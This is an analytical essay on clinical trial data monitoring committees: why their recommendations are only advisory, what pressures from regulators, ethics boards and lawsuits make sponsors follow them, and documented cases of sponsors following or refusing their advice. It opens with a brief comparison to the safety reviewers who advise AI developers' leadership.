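# Advisory safety recommendations and what makes them binding in practice: clinical trial monitoring committees and AI developers' safety reviewers

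## What a trial monitoring committee does and who decides

A data monitoring committee, sometimes called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is running and recommend that it continue, change or stop. The sponsor, the company or institution legally responsible for the trial, makes the decision and may reject the committee's advice.

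Safety reviewers at companies that develop AI models are in a similar position to trial monitoring committees. They assess the evidence of risk and advise the company's leadership, which decides. Such advice can still become binding in practice, meaning that the decision-maker follows it even when it would prefer not to, because the consequences of refusing are too serious. Those consequences depend on the powers of other bodies around the adviser. In a clinical trial, five bodies matter.

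### Who can order what

The sponsor starts the trial and answers for it to the authorities. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) states that a committee's recommendations do not bind the sponsor, that "the ultimate responsibility for a clinical trial rests with the study Sponsor," and that "only the Sponsor has the capability to stop the study." *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also leaves the final decision on discontinuing a trial to the sponsor.

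Some sponsors also appoint a steering committee to direct the trial. It usually includes people from the sponsor, and may also include outside experts and investigators (the doctors who run the trial at individual hospitals). The sponsor decides how much authority the committee has. In the plan for an English trial of a new tuberculosis skin test, the monitoring committee makes recommendations to the steering committee, which makes the final decision on whether the trial continues (Rangaka, Hamada and colleagues, 2021, *Randomised controlled trial to evaluate the effectiveness of using the RD-1-based C-Tb*).

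While a trial runs, the monitoring committee looks at results by treatment group, or "arm". The sponsor, the steering committee and the investigators should not see how the arms compare, so that hopes and fears about the treatment do not affect how they run the trial. Even in a trial like the tuberculosis one, where everybody knows which test each participant received, only the monitoring committee sees the accumulating figures by arm.

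Ethics boards and regulators also oversee trials from outside. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States and an ethics committee in Europe, approves research on people and can suspend or withdraw that approval. A trial may have many ethics boards, each responsible for the patients at its own site, but only one monitoring committee. The regulator oversees the trial as a whole. In the United States, the regulator is the FDA, which can impose a clinical hold, an order that a trial may not start or continue.

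| Body | Sees results by arm during the trial | What it may order | What it may only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Normally no | Starting, changing or stopping the trial | Nothing; it holds the decision, within limits set by ethics boards and regulators |
| Steering committee | No | Whatever the sponsor has delegated to it | Everything else about running the trial |
| Data monitoring committee | Yes | Nothing about the trial's course | Continuing, changing, pausing or stopping |
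| Ethics board | Normally no | Suspension or withdrawal of its approval; it must also approve changes to the trial plan | Ethical questions on which a sponsor consults it |
| Regulator | Normally no | A halt to the trial; major changes need its consent | Design questions on which a sponsor consults it |

### One recommendation from start to finish

FDA's 2006 guidance gives the example of a company testing a diabetes drug in a trial where some participants have heart attacks. Because diabetes itself raises the risk of heart attack, nobody can blame the drug for any single case. Only a comparison of the trial's arms can reveal a problem, and only the monitoring committee can make that comparison.

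Before the committee meets, a statistician, preferably one independent of the sponsor, prepares a report in two parts. The open part gives pooled figures on matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. The sponsor receives this part and can attend an open session to discuss it, where it may also share news from other trials of the drug. The sponsor's representatives then leave, and the members and the statistician review the results by arm in a closed session. Some sponsors want a representative in the closed session too. FDA discourages this, and recommends that committees that allow it keep the option of a further session for members only.

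Suppose the group taking the diabetes drug has more heart attacks than the comparison group. The committee has to judge whether the excess is real, because it compares many kinds of adverse event at every meeting and some imbalances will turn up by chance. It also has to weigh the excess against the drug's benefits, which is why FDA wants committees to see data on effectiveness as well as safety.

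For each interim analysis, the monitoring plan normally sets a formal boundary, which is the size of benefit that would justify stopping the trial early. Planners choose the boundaries so that repeated looks at the data do not push the overall chance of a false positive above the intended level. The committee may still recommend continuing after the results cross a boundary, for instance because a safety concern has appeared in the meantime. Stopping for apparent harm requires weaker evidence than stopping for apparent benefit.

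The committee then decides on a recommendation. Its charter, the written rules that the sponsor and members agree on in advance, identifies the voting members and defines a quorum. FDA's draft does not require a particular majority. In practice, the committee aims for agreement. The 2006 guidance describes a good chair as someone who can integrate differing views and move the members toward consensus.

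The data monitoring committee (DMC) most often issues a single line, for which FDA suggests the wording "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." For the diabetes drug, the committee might instead recommend a lower dose, the exclusion of patients with heart disease, a new warning on the consent form, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. It puts the recommendation and its reasons in writing and may then discuss them with the sponsor. It should share only the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision, because a sponsor that learns the figures and then continues the trial is no longer blind. For the same reason, the European Medicines Agency warns sponsors against trying to learn about results by questioning the committee.

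A recommendation to stop a trial calls for more care. Under the European procedure, before making this recommendation, the monitoring committee should review all the evidence with external experts in closed session, and recruitment may pause meanwhile. If the committee then recommends stopping and the steering committee disagrees, both should make every effort to reconcile their views. As a further step, the European Medicines Agency suggests a closed meeting to reach a common decision with managers who are independent of the trial and senior enough to decide. If they still cannot agree, the monitoring committee may see no choice but to approach the ethics committee or the regulator directly.

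The sponsor, or a steering committee with delegated authority, then decides whether to accept the recommendation. If it accepts a change that removes an immediate danger, it makes the change at once and files the paperwork afterwards. Other changes to the protocol, the trial's official plan, generally need approval first from the ethics board, the regulator or both. If the sponsor rejects a recommendation, European guidance calls for a documented justification.

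The sponsor can safely tell investigators that the committee has met and recommends no change. Investigators should hear immediately about important safety recommendations that affect patient care or recruitment, and about a recommendation to stop the trial once the sponsor has accepted it. The worst outcome is for them to hear opposing views on whether the trial should continue, which the European Medicines Agency says puts them in "an impossible situation". Some would withdraw and others would change which patients they enrol, so the dispute would bias the results.

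### Where the rules come from

Monitoring committees have existed since the early 1960s. In 1967 an outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal committees to what was then the National Heart Institute. According to FDA, the group reasoned that someone had to examine data as they came in to keep participants safe, but that people close to a trial's design and conduct could not be fully objective about the results. For decades the committees mostly monitored large government-funded trials that measured deaths or serious illness. Drug companies did not widely adopt them until the 1990s.

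FDA regulations still require a monitoring committee in only one case, research in emergency settings where participants cannot all give informed consent (21 CFR 50.24). Funders such as the NIH have their own policies requiring committees in certain trials. For other trials, FDA offers guidance, which creates no legal duties of its own and uses "should" to mean a suggestion. When FDA finalized its 2001 draft *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* in March 2006, it did not recommend a committee for most studies and thought one usually unwarranted in early-phase trials.

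FDA's draft guidance of February 2024 would replace the 2006 text. It reflects the spread of these committees to trials of modest size, rare diseases and some early-phase work, and in it FDA "strongly recommends" a committee wherever participants are at risk of serious illness or death. The comment period ended on 15 April 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, objected in its comments that the text seemed to be written mainly for drugs.

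The draft appears not to have become final. The most recent evidence is *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated post by the trial-services company Advarra. The post was online in August 2026 and describes the draft as neither final nor in effect. One vendor's post is weak evidence, but if it is right, the 2006 guidance still applies. The committee is advisory in both versions, so the draft's status makes little difference to who decides.

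International rules also keep the final decision with the sponsor. ICH E6(R3) is the current edition of the good clinical practice standard that regulators in many countries share. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor "may consider" establishing an independent monitoring committee, which recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. Any committee whose work could affect participants' safety should have relevant expertise and written procedures, manage conflicts of interest, and document its decisions. In the European Union, the main part of this edition took effect on 23 July 2025, and a second annex follows on 15 January 2027.

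### Why the committee only advises

One reason the sponsor has the final say is that it is legally responsible for the trial. It has to monitor the trial, report serious unexpected reactions to the regulator and the investigators, and get approval for changes. The European Medicines Agency concludes from this responsibility that the sponsor must decide whether to follow the committee's advice. If the committee could give orders, the sponsor would be responsible for decisions it had not made.

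The other reason the committee lacks power is that control of the trial's design has to stay with people who have not seen the results. A separate committee reviews the data so that the sponsor can remain blind. Over several years, new drugs may reach the market, other trials may report, or enrolment may falter, and the sponsor may need to change the outcome it measures or the patients it admits. A blind sponsor can do this without anyone suspecting that it steered the trial toward a better result. The monitoring committee cannot, because it knows which change would help the drug. FDA therefore wants charters to state that the committee has no role in redesigning a trial after seeing unblinded data. The committee's own proposals should mostly concern safety or follow rules fixed beforehand. FDA noted in 2006 that a blind sponsor also has fewer worries under securities law, since its staff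 have no secret knowledge of how a valuable product is doing.

### Should the recommendation bind?

The case for a binding committee can start from the reasoning of 1967. If people close to a trial cannot judge its interim results objectively, they are unlikely to judge a recommendation about those results objectively either, and a commercial sponsor also has money at stake. The sponsor must either decide with less information than its advisers have or look at the interim data and no longer be blinded. A committee that could stop the trial itself would spare the sponsor that choice. Leaving the final decision with the sponsor also adds to the considerable influence it already has over the committee. The sponsor generally selects the members, sets their task and pays them, and FDA conceded in 2006 that such committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent".

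One argument against making committee recommendations binding is that committees make mistakes. Early estimates of a treatment's effect are unstable, and FDA warns that a poorly chosen committee may make unwarranted recommendations or think too little about their consequences. A sponsor can contest a recommendation through the European reconciliation procedure, but a binding order would take effect even if the sponsor disagreed. A trial that has stopped and told its investigators why is very hard to restart. Members may also meet as rarely as once a year, and they have none of the sponsor's duties toward participants or regulators. A decision to stop early for benefit must also consider more than the interim data, such as whether the trial has gathered enough evidence on safety and lasting effect to support approval. Finally, regulators and ethics boards can already halt a trial against the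 sponsor's wishes.

These replies are convincing where the committee wants to redesign a trial or end it early for success. They are weaker as arguments against giving it a narrow power to suspend enrolment when participants seem to be coming to harm. The committee needs less proof to call for a pause, a pause is reversible, and this is where the sponsor has the strongest commercial reason to resist. The defence of a purely advisory role then rests on the principle of undivided responsibility and on two factual assumptions: that sponsors seldom refuse sound safety advice, and that regulators or ethics boards would find out in time if one did.

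## Whether the committee's advice binds in practice

Sponsors may well follow their monitoring committees' recommendations almost always, as is widely believed. That would not show whether the advice binds in practice, because a sponsor gives up nothing by following a recommendation it agrees with.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. For example, top executives have formal authority over a company's divisions but often rubber-stamp the projects the divisions propose. In a clinical trial, the sponsor has formal authority, and the monitoring committee may or may not have real authority.

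The two economists trace real authority to information. In their model, a boss (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") each try to find out which of several possible projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent finds out, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × e, although he has no formal power at all. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, the principal can expect a payoff of

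E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the profit from her favourite project and α is the share of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite. An α close to 1 means that their aims nearly coincide.

Blinding a sponsor keeps E, its chance of knowing which treatment is doing better, close to zero. If that chance were 5% and the committee's were 90% (both figures are invented), the committee's proposal would settle the matter 85.5% of the time. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), a British review known as DAMOCLES, describes the same advantage in practice, in that anyone who challenges a committee's recommendation has to do so, at least at first, without having seen the interim data.

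Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates gain real authority when decisions are urgent, because the boss has no time to investigate thoroughly, and when the two deal with each other repeatedly, because the boss can build a reputation for not interfering. Both conditions hold in many trials. A warning that patients may be dying leaves little time for a second opinion. Few people are qualified to serve on these committees, and the same ones serve repeatedly, so a sponsor known for ignoring its committees might struggle to fill the next one.

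The committee's better information cannot fully explain its real authority. In the model, an uninformed principal has no preferred project because all of them look alike to her. An uninformed sponsor, however, prefers to continue a trial it has already paid for, so its ignorance gives it no reason to welcome a recommendation to stop. The sponsor also tends to become informed when the stakes are highest, because it needs to see some figures before it can judge such a recommendation. The committee then loses much of its advantage, and if the sponsor still disagrees, the committee's real authority must have another source.

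### Agreement and deference

A high rate of compliance proves little about whether a committee's advice binds the sponsor. In an invented example, a committee issues 100 recommendations, 95 to continue a trial and 5 to stop one. The sponsor accepts all 95 recommendations to continue. It ends three of the five trials that the committee advised stopping, which it already wanted to end, and refuses to end the other two. The sponsor has followed 98% of the advice even though it refused every recommendation it disliked.

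Committees can also anticipate refusal. Members who doubt that the sponsor will stop a trial may ask for a new warning on the consent form instead. If the sponsor agrees, this is recorded as an accepted recommendation. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result about communication. When the boss keeps formal authority and her aims differ enough from her subordinate's, he may share less information for fear of how she will use it. When their aims are close, subordination can encourage him to share more.

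Grant and colleagues cite commentators who want some of the trial's staff at committee meetings, so that the advice reflects the concerns of "the people who have to accept the advice". They expect fewer overrides as a result, and they are probably right. But if the staff's objections soften the advice before the committee issues it, those objections will never show up as refusals.

A sponsor's deference may also go unrecorded. A sponsor that expects a recommendation to stop, and knows it could not refuse, may end the trial before the committee writes anything down. For these reasons, the informative cases are those where the sponsor demonstrably wanted to continue but followed the recommendation even though doing so was expensive.

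### When a sponsor would override

Suppose a committee has advised a sponsor to stop a trial, and the sponsor cares only about money. It will override the advice if

G > p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

G is the expected gain from overriding the committee's advice instead of complying. Each C is the cost of one sanction, and each p is the probability that overriding will cause that sanction. A lawsuit does not count if injured patients would have filed it anyway.

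The figures in the table are invented and in millions of US dollars. The sponsor faces two possible sanctions: a clinical hold, which would cost it 400, and lawsuits, which would cost it 1,000.

| Situation | Gain from overriding | Expected cost of a hold | Expected cost of lawsuits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sanctions are possible | 300 | 0.7 × 400 = 280 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 300 is less than 380: complies |
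| No regulator can impose a hold | 300 | 0 | 100 | 300 is more than 100: overrides |
| The regulator is less likely to find out | 300 | 0.4 × 400 = 160 | 100 | 300 is more than 260: overrides |
| No hold, but the advice lowers the sponsor's hopes for the drug | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 is less than 100: complies |

The sponsor follows the committee's advice when it faces both the hold and the risk of lawsuits. Without the hold, it overrides the advice because lawsuits are too unlikely to deter it, even though they could cost more than three times what it stands to gain. Their probability would have to rise from 10% to at least 30% to deter the sponsor on their own.

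The third row shows how much the sponsor's decision depends on whether the regulator learns of the rejected advice. The 0.7 chance of a hold is the chance that the regulator learns of the rejection multiplied by the chance that it then acts, for example 0.875 × 0.8. If the chance of learning falls to 0.5, the chance of a hold falls to 0.4, and the sponsor overrides the committee even though the regulator's powers and its willingness to use them have not changed.

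In the last row, the committee's advice changes the sponsor's gain from continuing. Suppose the gain of 300 came from a 30% chance of owning a drug worth 1,200, minus 60 to finish the trial. News of a serious safety problem might reduce that chance to 10%, which leaves a gain of 60. The sponsor would still like to continue, but the threat of lawsuits is now enough to stop it. At a 5% chance the gain is zero, and the sponsor has no reason to disagree with its committee. Well-founded advice is therefore easier to follow, because the sponsor learns from it that continuing is worth less.

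This rule leaves out a good deal. Many of the people who run trials are doctors who would stop a harmful one without any threat, and a public institute may want the same things as its committee. The executives who decide may also have careers and bonuses that depend on this one drug. A company may fear a ruinous loss more than its average cost would suggest. One sanction can also lead to another, since a hold may encourage patients to sue. Grant and colleagues report that rejecting a committee's advice can cause a great deal of friction and sometimes leads members to resign. Sponsors can't be expected to multiply out the rule's terms, but the rule helps show which backstop makes the committee's advice binding and what would happen if that backstop disappeared.

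### How often sponsors follow the advice

No one seems to have measured how often trial organisers follow a committee's advice. The claim that they usually do rests mainly on the judgement of people with long experience of trials. Grant and colleagues ask whether anyone ever overrules a committee and answer, "Not very often, it would seem". They cite one of these experienced people, Brown, for the view that certain kinds of recommendation generally prevail, and add that it would be "unusual, although not impossible" for organisers to reject advice to stop early for safety or benefit.

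They base this partly on an earlier survey by George of North American cooperative groups, which are networks of research centres that run trials together. Of the 11 groups that responded, one knew of a trial in which someone had overruled a committee's decision to end or modify it. That suggests overrides were rare, but the survey did not count recommendations, so this could have been one override among ten stop recommendations or among hundreds. As research networks, the groups also had less to lose from ending a trial than a company with a drug to sell.

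Evidence on companies is especially thin. In the DAMOCLES survey of trials then under way, Grant and colleagues obtained details of data monitoring for only seven industry-sponsored trials, and only two of those had a formal monitoring committee. They also surveyed major organisations involved in trials. Of the 20 that had terms of reference for committees, 18 treated the committee's report as advice and two considered it binding.

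*The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) gives some idea of what committees' advice leads to. It reviewed 1,772 trials published in eight leading medical journals between 2000 and 2005, of which 586 reported some use of interim analysis, most of them with a monitoring committee. Of those 586, 457 ran to their planned end or beyond it, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 for harm, 28 because they had little chance of a useful result, and 26 for other reasons.

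These figures make the invented example of 100 recommendations plausible. More than three-quarters of the trials continued, which is normally what a sponsor wants. Fewer than 4% stopped for harm, which is when a commercial sponsor has the most reason to resist the committee's advice.

Tharmanathan and colleagues counted how often one type of proposal was accepted. In 27 trials, someone who had reviewed the interim data, usually the monitoring committee, recommended changing the number of participants or the length of the trial to keep its statistical power. The organisers made the change in 26 (96%). This rate is not a good measure of deference, because a change that gives a trial a better chance of a clear result is often in the sponsor's interest. The review also relied on published reports, and many trials that stop early are never published.

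A count of accepted recommendations would miss what happened in CAPRICORN, a trial in the review that tested the heart drug carvedilol, where a remark by the monitoring committee led to a change in the trial's main outcome. The committee observed that fewer patients were dying than expected and that the trial could not be completed at its original size and power. The steering committee chose the remedy. It changed the main outcome from deaths alone to deaths or hospital admissions for heart disease, and kept deaths as a second main outcome with a much stricter test. The drug then failed on both measures, though Tharmanathan and colleagues note that it would have passed the original test.

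To measure properly how often sponsors defer to committees, a researcher would need a list of every recommendation that sponsors disliked, including those that never led to a publication, and evidence of what each sponsor had wanted. These records are hard to get because committees meet in private. One experienced member told the DAMOCLES interviewers that closed sessions should have no minutes, because minutes leave the committee exposed.

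### Cases in which sponsors followed the advice

The best-known commercial example is torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol. The committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and the drug's development on 2 December 2006, although it had invested heavily in torcetrapib and had promoted it to investors that same week. But the case does not show that Pfizer complied out of fear of sanctions. It had little to gain from continuing, because a cholesterol drug with more deaths than its comparison group had little chance of approval.

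Publicly funded trials provide quicker and clearer examples of compliance with a committee's advice, but weaker evidence that sponsors will follow advice against their own interests. In a British trial of chemotherapy for small cell lung cancer, patients who took the drug etoposide by mouth survived a median of 130 days, compared with 183 days for those on standard intravenous treatment. The monitoring committee recommended ending recruitment. Grant and colleagues report that the organisers closed the trial in September 1995, as soon as they received the recommendation, with 339 of the planned 450 patients enrolled. The sponsor, the UK Medical Research Council, had no product to protect.

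In RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, the committee recommended on 11 May 2022 that the investigators stop testing higher doses of steroids in patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen, but continue in patients on ventilators or similar support. The investigators followed both recommendations. They kept recruiting ventilated patients until 31 March 2024, when the funding ended (Abani, Abani and colleagues, 2025, *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*). Here too, the committee and the investigators wanted much the same thing.

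In PRISM-PLUS, a trial of anti-clotting drugs, the monitoring committee saw a high relative risk of death in one of the three treatment groups and recommended dropping that group. The sponsor agreed, but the principal investigator, the doctor leading the trial, said publicly that stopping the group had been inappropriate. Grant and colleagues present this as an example of the trouble that public disagreements cause. The case also shows that advice can prevail over a senior opponent if that opponent does not hold the formal authority.

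The Women's Health Initiative, a US government study of health after menopause, had two hormone trials that ended differently. One tested oestrogen combined with progestin. On 31 May 2002 its monitoring committee found that the excess of breast cancers had crossed the planned boundary, judged that the overall harm outweighed the benefits, and recommended stopping. The trial ended that summer. The other tested oestrogen alone in nearly 11,000 women who had had a hysterectomy. It showed more strokes and no protection against heart disease, and the committee's members disagreed about whether to stop. A divided committee gives its sponsor no clear recommendation to follow or reject, so the decision fell to the National Institutes of Health, which funded and sponsored the study and held formal authority over it. It ended the treatment in February 2004.

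### Cases in which someone refused

Grant and colleagues name the Alpha trial as an exception to the rule that advice to stop a trial is followed. They also describe at length an unnamed trial in which such advice was refused. These may be the same trial, so it is safest to count them as one.

The anonymous trial compared two treatments for an advanced disease, with a placebo for some patients. Before its last scheduled meeting, the monitoring committee had seen only moderate differences between the groups, and these were not all in the same direction. It concluded that more data were unlikely to change the findings and recommended stopping. The coordinating committee, which ran the trial, refused and asked to continue for a short period. The monitoring committee reluctantly agreed. The trial ran for seven more months, and by the end an earlier hint that one treatment prolonged survival had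 disappeared.

The members said they were surprised and a little disappointed, but they did not think the coordinating committee had acted wrongly, because neither treatment seemed worse and continuing would not disadvantage anybody. By the override rule, even a modest scientific gain justified refusing the advice, because the expected sanctions were close to zero. Grant and colleagues quote another commentator who similarly says that a sponsor "might freely override" advice to end a trial early where no ethical issue arises.

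Refusals of a committee's advice to continue a trial are easier to find. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a trial of steroids for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, between 1983 and 1986. By the monitoring committee's second meeting in 1985, the results had reached the boundary for concluding that steroids made no difference to deaths overall. But among 51 patients with one type of bacterial blood infection, deaths were 75% lower with steroids. The committee recommended continuing the trial to see whether the trend held up.

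A separate evaluation committee at the department ended the trial instead. Its members pointed out that the apparent benefit rested on only eight deaths. They had not invited the monitoring committee to the meeting where they reviewed the data. The monitoring committee appealed, and the dispute went to two anonymous independent reviewers, who agreed with ending the trial because it had answered its original question. Grant and colleagues say it is unclear why the evaluation committee was looking at the results. Once the evaluation committee had seen them, the monitoring committee lost its real authority, because it no longer knew more than the people it was advising.

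Some trial experts want charters to say in advance how to settle disputes over the monitoring committee's advice. One arrangement, used in several industry trials, refers the dispute to a panel of two people from the sponsor, two from the steering committee and one outsider acceptable to both. Grant and colleagues report that such panels have sometimes backed the monitoring committee and sometimes gone against it. This suggests that sponsors who override a committee are not always putting their own interests ahead of sound advice.

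An unusual dispute arose over a trial of anatibant, an experimental drug for brain injury. *The BRAIN TRIAL* recounts that on 1 November 2007 the trial's safety board became worried by results from 140 patients and showed some of those results to the steering committee. The steering committee suspended recruitment until the board could review all 228 patients enrolled by then. A High Court dispute over the trial between the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and a company called Xytis delayed that review by seven months. The court issued an injunction that prohibited both the safety board and the steering committee from deciding or even recommending that the trial end. Meanwhile, the company that packed the drug gave the sponsor the list of which patients had received it, and the sponsor ran three analyses of its own.

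In March 2008 the court dismissed all claims against the School and lifted the injunction. The board reviewed the full data on 6 June and said that recruitment could restart, but the trial lost its funding and ended anyway. The case is hard to class as a refusal, since the board never got as far as recommending termination. It does show that a determined party can weaken an adviser by preventing the advice or by obtaining the adviser's information, neither of which would appear in a count of rejected recommendations.

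### Why it is easier to end a trial than to continue one

In the one clear documented refusal to stop a trial, nobody thought that patients were being harmed. In the other documented refusals, sponsors overrode advice to continue. The override rule predicts this pattern, because nearly all the sanctions apply to a sponsor that continues a dangerous trial. A regulator or ethics board can halt such a trial, and injured patients can sue. When a sponsor ends a useful trial, there is nothing left to halt and usually nobody with an obvious injury, and regulators do not make a company keep paying for a trial it no longer wants.

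The standard example is CONVINCE, a trial that compared the blood-pressure drug verapamil with older treatments in about 16,600 patients. Its sponsor closed it two years early for commercial reasons. Grant and colleagues mention another case, published in 2003, in which the sponsor stopped a trial that the monitoring committee wanted to continue. In an invented example, if closing a trial saves the sponsor $80 million but carries a 5% chance of losing $100 million in reputation and future business, the sponsor weighs $80 million against an expected loss of $5 million. The lost knowledge may be worth far more than $80 million to future patients, but the sponsor does not count that loss.

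A sponsor that stops a trial for financial reasons is often not rejecting its committee's advice. "Continue as designed" usually means that the committee sees no reason in the data to stop, not that the sponsor must find more money. Grant and colleagues suggest that sponsors are less likely to overturn advice to stop than advice to continue, because a recommendation to continue remains subject to practical matters such as funding and recruitment. The sepsis trial involved a real disagreement about what the results meant, whereas stopping CONVINCE was a business decision of a kind that committees have no say in.

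Some trials end without an independent committee to consult. *Repeat Ablation for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* reports on a German trial of a procedure for an irregular heartbeat, supported by a grant from the device maker Boston Scientific. The company withdrew its money because recruitment was slow, and the steering committee helped wind down the trial. Nobody involved had seen results by treatment group, which at least avoids the suspicion that the company withdrew because it disliked them.

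A sponsor's own interest protects some useful trials, because a company that needs a trial to get its drug approved has a strong reason to finish it. This protection is weakest when the drug is already on sale and the trial might show that a cheaper rival works as well, since a clear answer can then hurt the sponsor. Participants also lose if such a trial ends early, because they accepted its risks partly to produce that answer.

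None of the cases above involves a sponsor refusing a recommendation made on grounds of harm. Backstops may deter such refusals, but sponsors may also hide them. A sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have strong reasons to keep quiet, while one that ended a trial for lack of money can say so in a journal. The absence of such cases is therefore weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks.

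One-sided pressure has a drawback even when it works, because sponsors who dare not reject a recommendation to stop for harm will also follow a mistaken one. Early results can mislead. In a US trial of two HIV drugs with 467 patients, the committee saw in August 1991 that the disease had progressed or the patient had died in 39 cases on one drug and 19 on the other. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the drugs were equally good. The committee judged the evidence inconclusive and recommended continuing. A year later the totals were 152 and 157, which if anything favored the drug that had looked worse. Grant and colleagues credit the committee with preventing a premature end to the trial. If it had recommended stopping, a sponsor worried about holds and lawsuits would have had little reason to object.

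## How regulators and ethics boards stand behind the committee

If a sponsor refuses advice to stop a trial, the authorities do not immediately halt it. Under European guidance, the sponsor should record its reasons, try to settle the disagreement and tell the authorities, who can then halt the trial themselves. In the United States, the authorities are more likely to learn of the problem because the sponsor must report dangers. There seem to be no published cases of a sponsor defying a warning of harm, so this account relies on legal texts and guidance, and it is unknown how the full process would work in practice.

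### After the sponsor refuses

Suppose the committee monitoring the diabetes drug recommends ending the trial because of the heart attacks, and the sponsor refuses. In Europe, the sponsor should document its reasons and go through the reconciliation procedure with the committee. The European Medicines Agency says a sponsor that still refuses is "strongly advised" to notify the ethics committees and regulators.

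This advice applies whenever a sponsor refuses a recommendation to stop a trial, even if the committee's reason is that the trial is unlikely to produce a useful result. It also applies when a sponsor refuses a substantial change, such as one the committee wants for safety. The agency sets no deadline for the notice, and the document does not require the sponsor to disclose the dispute. The agency separately expects regulators to receive unexpected safety findings as soon as possible, so they should get the heart attack figures even if they are not told about the disagreement.

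The table separates what sponsors must do from what regulators only advise.

| Situation | Duty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A US sponsor receives a safety finding from its committee | Investigate it promptly, and report it if the drug may be the cause | Tell FDA about every safety recommendation, even if the events were not serious |
| A US sponsor concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk | End the trials that carry the risk within five working days of deciding that they should end, and notify FDA, ethics boards and investigators | Discuss the right course with FDA as soon as possible |
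| A European sponsor refuses advice to stop | No duty to announce the refusal itself in the agency's guidance | Justify and document the refusal, and notify ethics committees and regulators |
| FDA imposes a clinical hold | Enrol nobody new, and take current patients off the drug unless FDA permits otherwise | None; the hold is an order |

### What the regulator hears

US reporting rules concern the danger to participants, not the dispute about it. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a sponsor to promptly investigate all the safety information it receives, and the FDA counts a committee's findings as such information. If the committee reports more heart attacks in the group taking the drug and recommends a change to the trial, that message could count as a report of serious unexpected harm.

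The sponsor then has to judge whether the drug is responsible. According to the trial-services company WCG, the findings that require a report include an analysis of grouped results showing that particular events occur more often among patients taking the drug. If the sponsor's investigation shows that an event is reportable after all, the sponsor must tell FDA within 15 calendar days. It can include the monitoring committee's report in its own. The investigators also receive the finding and generally pass it on to their ethics boards.

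FDA's 2024 draft keeps this division between duty and advice. As National Law Review summarises it, a sponsor must investigate a recommendation based on a possible link between the product and serious unexpected events, and must inform FDA if it finds a reasonable possibility of a link. FDA only advises sponsors to report all other safety recommendations to it, as it did in 2006.

These rules have a weakness, because the sponsor that rejected the committee's advice also decides whether the danger is reportable. If a sponsor refuses to stop the diabetes trial because it thinks the extra heart attacks arose by chance, it can also conclude that the drug probably did not cause them and that it has nothing to report. FDA would then find out only if the sponsor followed the agency's advice or someone else spoke up.

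One reply is that reporting requires less evidence than stopping. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes the draft's statement that a committee's threshold for recommending termination "may be higher than the threshold for reporting serious risks". So by the time a committee wants to end a trial for harm, the evidence will usually be strong enough to require a report. This argument is persuasive when the drug group has many more deaths than the control group, but less so when the evidence of harm is weak. It does not apply when the committee wants to stop a trial that is harming nobody but has no realistic chance of showing a benefit.

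The rules also give sponsors a reason to report doubtful cases. A sponsor that fails to report an event may lose its permission to test the drug. Reporting is somewhat safer because the regulations do not treat a report as an admission, so the sponsor may still deny that the drug caused the event. However, a sponsor that sincerely sees no link may not think the case is doubtful.

### What the regulator can order

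A sponsor normally files an investigational new drug application (IND) to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States. One IND can cover several trials, and under eCFR rules a clinical hold can apply to some or all of them. A company that refuses to stop one trial of its diabetes drug therefore risks a halt to its other trials of the drug.

FDA may impose a hold at any phase if participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It may also impose one if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading. It can hold the larger phase 2 and 3 trials if their design clearly cannot meet their objectives. FDA makes these findings itself, so it does not need the sponsor to agree that the drug is dangerous.

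Rejecting a committee's advice is not itself a ground for a hold. FDA states that it will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor whether to accept a recommendation to stop. It assesses the same danger as the committee but applies its own legal test, so it might reach a different conclusion. Its power to impose holds supports well-founded warnings of harm much more than it supports the committee's authority in general. This is consistent with the anonymous trial, where the organisers rejected a recommendation to stop for lack of a useful difference and seem to have had little to fear.

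FDA normally tries to resolve a problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, but it can skip that step if patients face an immediate and serious risk. The director of the responsible FDA division, or someone acting for the director, can order the hold by telephone. FDA must then explain the hold in writing within 30 days.

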